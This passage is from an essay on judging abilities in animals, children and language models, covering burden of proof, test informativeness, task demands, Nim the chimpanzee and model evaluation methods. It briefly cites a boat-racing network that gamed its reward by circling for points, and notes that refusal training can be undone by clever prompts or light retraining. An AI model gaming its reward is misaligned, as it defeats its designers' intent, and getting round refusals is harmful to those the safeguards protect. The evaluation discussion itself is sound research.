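| Grammar in davinci2 and davinci3 | Unable, after poor answers | Those who credited the models | Comparing pairs of sentences | Learned many distinctions, judged single sentences badly |
| Language models and nested clauses | Unable, after GPT-2 failed | Those who credited models | Worked examples; written reasoning | Newer models can process them |
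| Language models and letter analogies | Able, after GPT-3 matched students | Critics, then defenders | An altered alphabet; letting GPT-4 run code | Counting explains some failures |
| Language models and false belief | Able, after early passes | Critics, then defenders | Altered stories; true-belief versions | Models respond to relevant facts and also to wording |
| Language models and long puzzles | Unable, after scores collapsed | Those who blamed the test | Solvable puzzles; shorter answers | Partly faults in the test, partly unreliable execution |

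Nobody formally assigned the burden of proof in these disputes, so the third column records who in practice had to come up with the next experiment. It was usually whoever disagreed with the latest striking result. Morgan's canon would have put the burden on the believers every time, but after Hans performed in front of a commission, the sceptics had to explain how he did it.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

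Suppose that before a test, a subject is as likely to have the ability as to lack it. A demanding test stops many subjects who have the ability, but few pass it without the ability. A light test lets nearly all the able subjects through, along with many of the others. With invented but reasonable figures:

| | Able subjects who pass | Unable subjects who pass | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
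|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demanding test** | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| **Light test** | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |

If 100 able and 100 unable subjects took the demanding test, 40 of the 45 who passed would be able, which gives the 89 per cent. Of the 155 who failed, 60 would be able, which gives the 39 per cent. A demanding test is therefore informative mainly when the subject passes, and a light test mainly when the subject fails.

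Many of the early claims in the table rested on the less informative of a test's two possible results. Piaget inferred that infants lacked object permanence because they failed a demanding test, and McGarrigle and Donaldson inferred that young children could conserve number because they passed an undemanding one. Both results supported these conclusions, but more weakly than they seemed to.

The figures also help explain why these disputes last so long. When people argue about task demands, the subject has usually failed the demanding test and passed the light one. If the two results are independent once we know whether the subject has the ability, this pattern puts the probability of ability at 59 per cent, which is hardly higher than before the tests, so the gap alone settles very little.

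A good control makes the test informative whether the subject passes or fails. If the researcher redesigns the light test so that only 10 per cent of subjects without the ability pass, instead of 40, a pass raises the probability to 90 per cent and a failure lowers it to 10. The redesigned test is no harder for subjects who have the ability.

People who start with different estimates can respond correctly to the same result and still disagree. After a pass on the demanding test, a sceptic who gave the subject a 10 per cent chance of having the ability should move to 47 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent should move to 89. A second good test would bring their estimates closer together.

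### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. If overattribution and underattribution have different costs, the lowest total cost on average comes from crediting the ability when

probability of ability > cost of overattribution / (cost of overattribution + cost of underattribution)

If overattribution and underattribution are equally bad, the threshold for attributing the ability is 50 per cent. If overattribution is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Even a pass on the demanding test then falls just short, but passing both tests raises the probability to 95 per cent, which is enough. If underattribution is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. Failing the light test then isn't enough to treat the ability as absent, because there is still a 14 per cent chance that the subject has it.

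Both situations arise with language models. Overattribution should be the greater worry for a hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions, and underattribution for a developer checking whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Harding and Sharadin (2024) similarly point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that we normally want a model to succeed often before we say that it can do something, but that a single success may be a concern if the task is producing hate speech.

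The consequences of a mistake affect only the decision. A hospital and a developer with the same test results should agree on how likely the model is to have the ability, even if they act differently.

### "That prompt just didn't work"

People often defend a language model by saying that a failure shows only that one prompt did not work. This fits what Harding and Sharadin take to be the usual view among practitioners, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. On that view, a single failure cannot show that the model is unable to do the task.

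The defence is sound for a single question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The model may have produced an unlucky answer, the question may be ambiguous, or the marking program may have misread the reply. In one case that Harding and Sharadin cite, GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding after an update, but only the layout of its code had changed, in a way the marking could not handle.

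The defence gets weaker as failures accumulate. If one suitable prompt in 20 would work, the chance that 100 prompts chosen at random all fail is about 0.6 per cent. After 100 failures and no successes, a researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 100 such prompts would work. But these estimates apply only to prompts like those already tried. If a model fails a hundred rewordings of a question that all forbid it to write out its reasoning, the failures don't show whether it would succeed without that restriction.

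Searching for a prompt that works creates the opposite risk. Suppose a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is 15. It has about a 2 per cent chance of passing with any one prompt, but if a researcher tries 50 prompts and the guesses are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing with at least one. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt using one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

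A newer model's success doesn't show that an older model had the same ability. GPT-4 did well when asked about grammar, but researchers have to test davinci2 itself to find out whether it could have done so with a better prompt. Similarly, a six-year-old's success on a false-belief test doesn't show that three-year-olds can pass it. A later model's success does refute the claim that no model of this general design could do the task.

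### What makes a task-demand excuse acceptable

Developmental and comparative psychologists always allowed excuses for failure, and rightly, since some were correct. But they came to expect certain things of anyone who offered one.

Anyone who blames a failure on a task demand should name that demand before seeing the new result, as Hare and colleagues did when they predicted that chimpanzees would do better in competition. It also helps to change only that demand. Webb and colleagues changed two things at once, giving GPT-4 both code and more room to reason.

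Voudouris and colleagues give an example of a demand specific to language models. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so in a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the tokens may not line up as the digits do when a person writes one number under the other. When researchers change how the digits are split into tokens, without changing the sum, models do much better. An evaluator should therefore check how the digits were split before attributing a model's errors on large numbers to poor arithmetic.

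Higher scores on a new test aren't enough to show competence, as the cases of the naughty teddy and the word "thinks" showed. The new test should include questions for which the answer that has become more common is wrong.

Finally, different methods should agree, because any one method may have an unnoticed flaw that a second is less likely to share. Tests of infants' reaching in the dark supported what looking tests had found about their understanding of hidden objects, but different methods of testing whether infants understand false belief have not agreed.

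### Why absence became the better conclusion for Nim

By the late 1970s several research teams had reported that apes could form sentences with signs or plastic symbols. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues tested this with Nim in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979). Nim's teachers recorded more than 19,000 sign combinations, which at first looked promising. In two-sign combinations, for instance, Nim put "more" first 974 times and last only 124 times, and simple habits about where to put each sign could not explain the overall pattern.

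Two other findings changed the researchers' conclusion. Over 19 months Nim's vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs long. Children's utterances get longer as they learn to combine words. Nim's longest utterance had 16 signs, but these were just "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" repeated, with "you" at the end.

The researchers also studied video of nine sessions. When Nim signed directly after a teacher, about 39 per cent of his utterances only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs, compared with about 18 per cent of young children's utterances. He often signed while the teacher was still signing. Neither his teachers nor the fluent signers who had watched him had noticed how much he depended on the teachers. Herbert Terrace later told Columbia Magazine that "we weren't paying attention to the teacher", whereas Pfungst had solved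 the case of Hans by watching the questioner.

Signing removed the need to speak, and Nim's vocabulary is evidence that he could meet most of the other demands. He could see, make and remember signs, and he was willing to use them. Anyone who blames his failure at grammar on task demands therefore has to identify a demand that would block grammar but not vocabulary.

Nim's schooling may well have held him back. He had 60 temporary volunteer teachers in under four years, many of them not fluent in sign language, and he became increasingly upset when they left. But if this explains his failure, apes with better teaching should have done better, so Terrace and colleagues looked at films of other signing apes, including Washoe and the gorilla Koko. In one film, all 35 of Washoe's sequences of two or more signs followed a prompt or a similar utterance from her teacher. A few films are limited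 evidence, but the filmmakers presumably didn't choose the worst examples.

After that, it was reasonable to expect those who still thought apes could learn grammar to run the next experiment. They could have met the challenge with a full video record of an ape making new, longer combinations without prompting.

Terrace later argued, in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, that chimpanzees cannot even learn words, because they use signs to get rewards and never simply to name things. Whether an animal names things without a reward is worth testing. But Terrace's conclusion about words depends on a stricter definition of a word than the 1979 study used to count Nim's vocabulary of 125, so Nim's results support it less well than they support the conclusion about grammar.

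### The complaint of a double standard

Some philosophers and psychologists think critics of AI have taken up only the half of this tradition that guards against overattribution. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that people judge neural networks by standards that humans would fail. (Neural networks, which include language models, are programs that learn by adjusting many connections between simple units.) He answers the common criticisms that networks need far too much data, make bizarre mistakes on altered images, cannot explain their decisions and exploit loopholes instead of solving problems.

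His answer about loopholes is the most convincing. In one well-known case, a network learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Human players of *Fallout 4* have likewise spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues to earn experience points. We blame the game's designers for rewarding the wrong thing, rather than concluding that the players can't understand games.

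Buckner points to experiments in which people chose one of several options and the experimenter secretly gave them another. Most readily explained why they had chosen the substitute. So people's explanations of their own choices are less reliable than they seem, and a network's failure to explain itself is a weak reason to think it works differently from us.

Buckner's answer about data is weaker. He argues that ten minutes with a toy may give an infant tens of thousands of training examples, not one. At his rate of ten to twelve images a second, the infant would see 6,000 to 7,200 images in that time, and he counts the replay of memories during sleep as further examples. But successive views of a toy are nearly identical, so the infant may learn much less from them than from the same number of different photographs.

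Showing that people share a network's faults removes an argument against the network. It doesn't show that the two work alike, and Buckner says he isn't trying to establish that. He also recommends keeping Morgan's canon as a guard against the opposite error of crediting networks with too much. He objects most to the word "real". Some critics have said that networks don't really learn because they can't justify what they have learned with formal definitions, but that standard would also imply that children don't really learn to walk.

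There is some direct evidence that researchers overestimate people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports a study in which 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and other minds. On average, they agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a task about supportive language, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A model that answered as most people do would lose marks on such a test. The result applies mainly to matters of judgement, and majority opinion should not decide the correct answer in subjects such as arithmetic.

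The two sides sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same experiment. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied the image features that make networks misclassify slightly altered pictures, and found that these features also help networks classify ordinary photographs. Removing them makes networks less accurate. Voudouris and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks rely on superficial patterns and do not recognise objects as people do. Buckner cites it as evidence that networks have found real regularities that people miss. Both can be right, because Voudouris and colleagues are discussing whether the ability is human-like, while Buckner is discussing whether it should count as intelligent. Researchers should specify which of these questions a claim about a network addresses before they argue about who has to prove it.

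### Mitchell's six principles

In a 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. The abstract, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, promises several recommendations, and Mitchell afterwards set out six in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

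- watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in machines
- doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other ways of getting the right answer
- vary the questions to see whether success carries over
- find out how the system gets its answers
- consider whether something unrelated to the ability caused a failure
- study the errors, and publish negative results

Mitchell thinks the second may be the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers worry almost exclusively about overattribution. These complaints can both be true if they are about different people. Cognitive scientists writing about a benchmark score may focus almost entirely on looking for shortcuts, which the company announcing the score has little reason to do.

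Studying errors can help with both problems. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. This suggests that training to predict text still affected the model's answers. A plain accuracy score would not distinguish such errors from mistakes about the task itself.

Mitchell also reports that researchers who publish negative results often hear that such results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. A result may go out of date as models improve, but that doesn't make it wrong about the model tested. Researchers also need negative results to tell what has improved.

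Voudouris and colleagues ask for much the same balance as Mitchell, but they also want the comparison to include animals. This would help when models and people differ but both are unusual. If researchers compare a language model only with adult humans, they can easily mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement of thinking.

### Whether the model is trying

An evaluator can mistake a model's failure for inability when the model was doing some other task. Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability allows for this. They say a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use the word loosely, without assuming that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add if adding explains its answers better than any other activity does.

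They propose asking a model for 23 + 34 and then varying the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add.

To evaluate a model, researchers would decide in advance how to check whether an answer is an attempt at the task. They would then ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that fail the check, and see how often the rest are right. When comparing two models, they should test each one under the conditions that suit it best, which is a version of the species-fair comparison.

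The definition helps explain why prompts and training have different effects. A few worked examples may get a model to attempt the intended task, while letting it write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to try. Harding and Sharadin argue that the ability usually survives, since a clever prompt or a little more training can bring the harmful answers back.

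The method's weak point is that it discards answers. A model that can't do hard sums may answer them at random, and random answers change when the wording changes. Researchers using the check would then count these failures as cases of not trying and discard them, although they are the best evidence that the model can't do the sums. Suppose researchers set 100 sums, discard 80 answers and find that 18 of the other 20 are right. The model scores 90 per cent on the sums it "tried", but only 18 of its 100 answers were both kept and correct. Harding and Sharadin accept that claims should be more cautious when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Researchers who use their method should report how many answers they discarded, and why.

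### Where models differ from children and animals

Unlike Hans, a language model may well have read the test and its answers, along with articles explaining how to pass. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect questions. Suppose half of all models, whether or not they have the ability, have memorised the answers to the demanding test in the earlier calculation. A model that passes then has only a 57 per cent probability of having the ability, instead of 89. Psychologists sometimes changed a test to rule out a suspected trick, but evaluators of language models routinely need new questions.

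Language models have no evolutionary history, so de Waal's argument from kinship and Halina's advice about associative learning don't apply to them. Because they learn from human writing, they are likely to give human-like answers whether or not the process behind those answers is human-like. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of a human-like process than it would be in an ape.

Another difference, noted by Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) in *Just aware enough*, is that people design artificial systems to meet particular needs, so an evaluator can ask what a system must have to do its job. This works well for a firefighting drone but less well for a language model, because its developers train it to predict text and often have to test it afterwards to find out what else it can do.

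It can also be unclear what is being tested. Hans was clearly separate from his questioner, but a language model usually comes with other software that filters its answers, adds hidden instructions or runs code. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same across all evaluations as part of the model. On that view, GPT-4 with and without the ability to run code is one model under two sets of conditions. But someone who can only use a product in which that ability is always available may reasonably care only about how the model and the software perform together.

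Researchers can retrain a model in a way that has no close parallel in animals. Harding and Sharadin treat success after a little training as indirect evidence that the ability was already there, though they count the retrained model as a different one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks on which a model has practically no chance of success from those it solves reliably. Many tasks fall between the two. For illustration, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The model could already do every step some of the time, even though the improvement looks like a new ability.

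Models are easier to study than animals or children in some ways. A researcher can start each trial with an identical copy of a model that has no memory of the last one, so trials don't have to be rationed as Povinelli rationed them. Researchers can also keep an untrained copy of a model and compare it with the trained one, whereas nobody could go back and test the children Bryant and Trabasso trained as they were before training.

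They can also examine a model's internal workings. The behaviour-reading objection lasted so long in ape research because two explanations predicted the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural check can't separate such explanations, and that researchers may have to examine and change what happens inside the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this by altering a model's internal activity to test the effect of the word "thinks".

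Researchers may still struggle to interpret what they find inside a model. When Google's researchers looked for the features that parts of an image-recognition network responded to, they got strange mixtures such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". Buckner notes that a similar method produced equally strange images from neurons in a living monkey's brain. Many models also have workings that their developers keep private, so outside researchers can study only their behaviour, much as they do with a chimpanzee.
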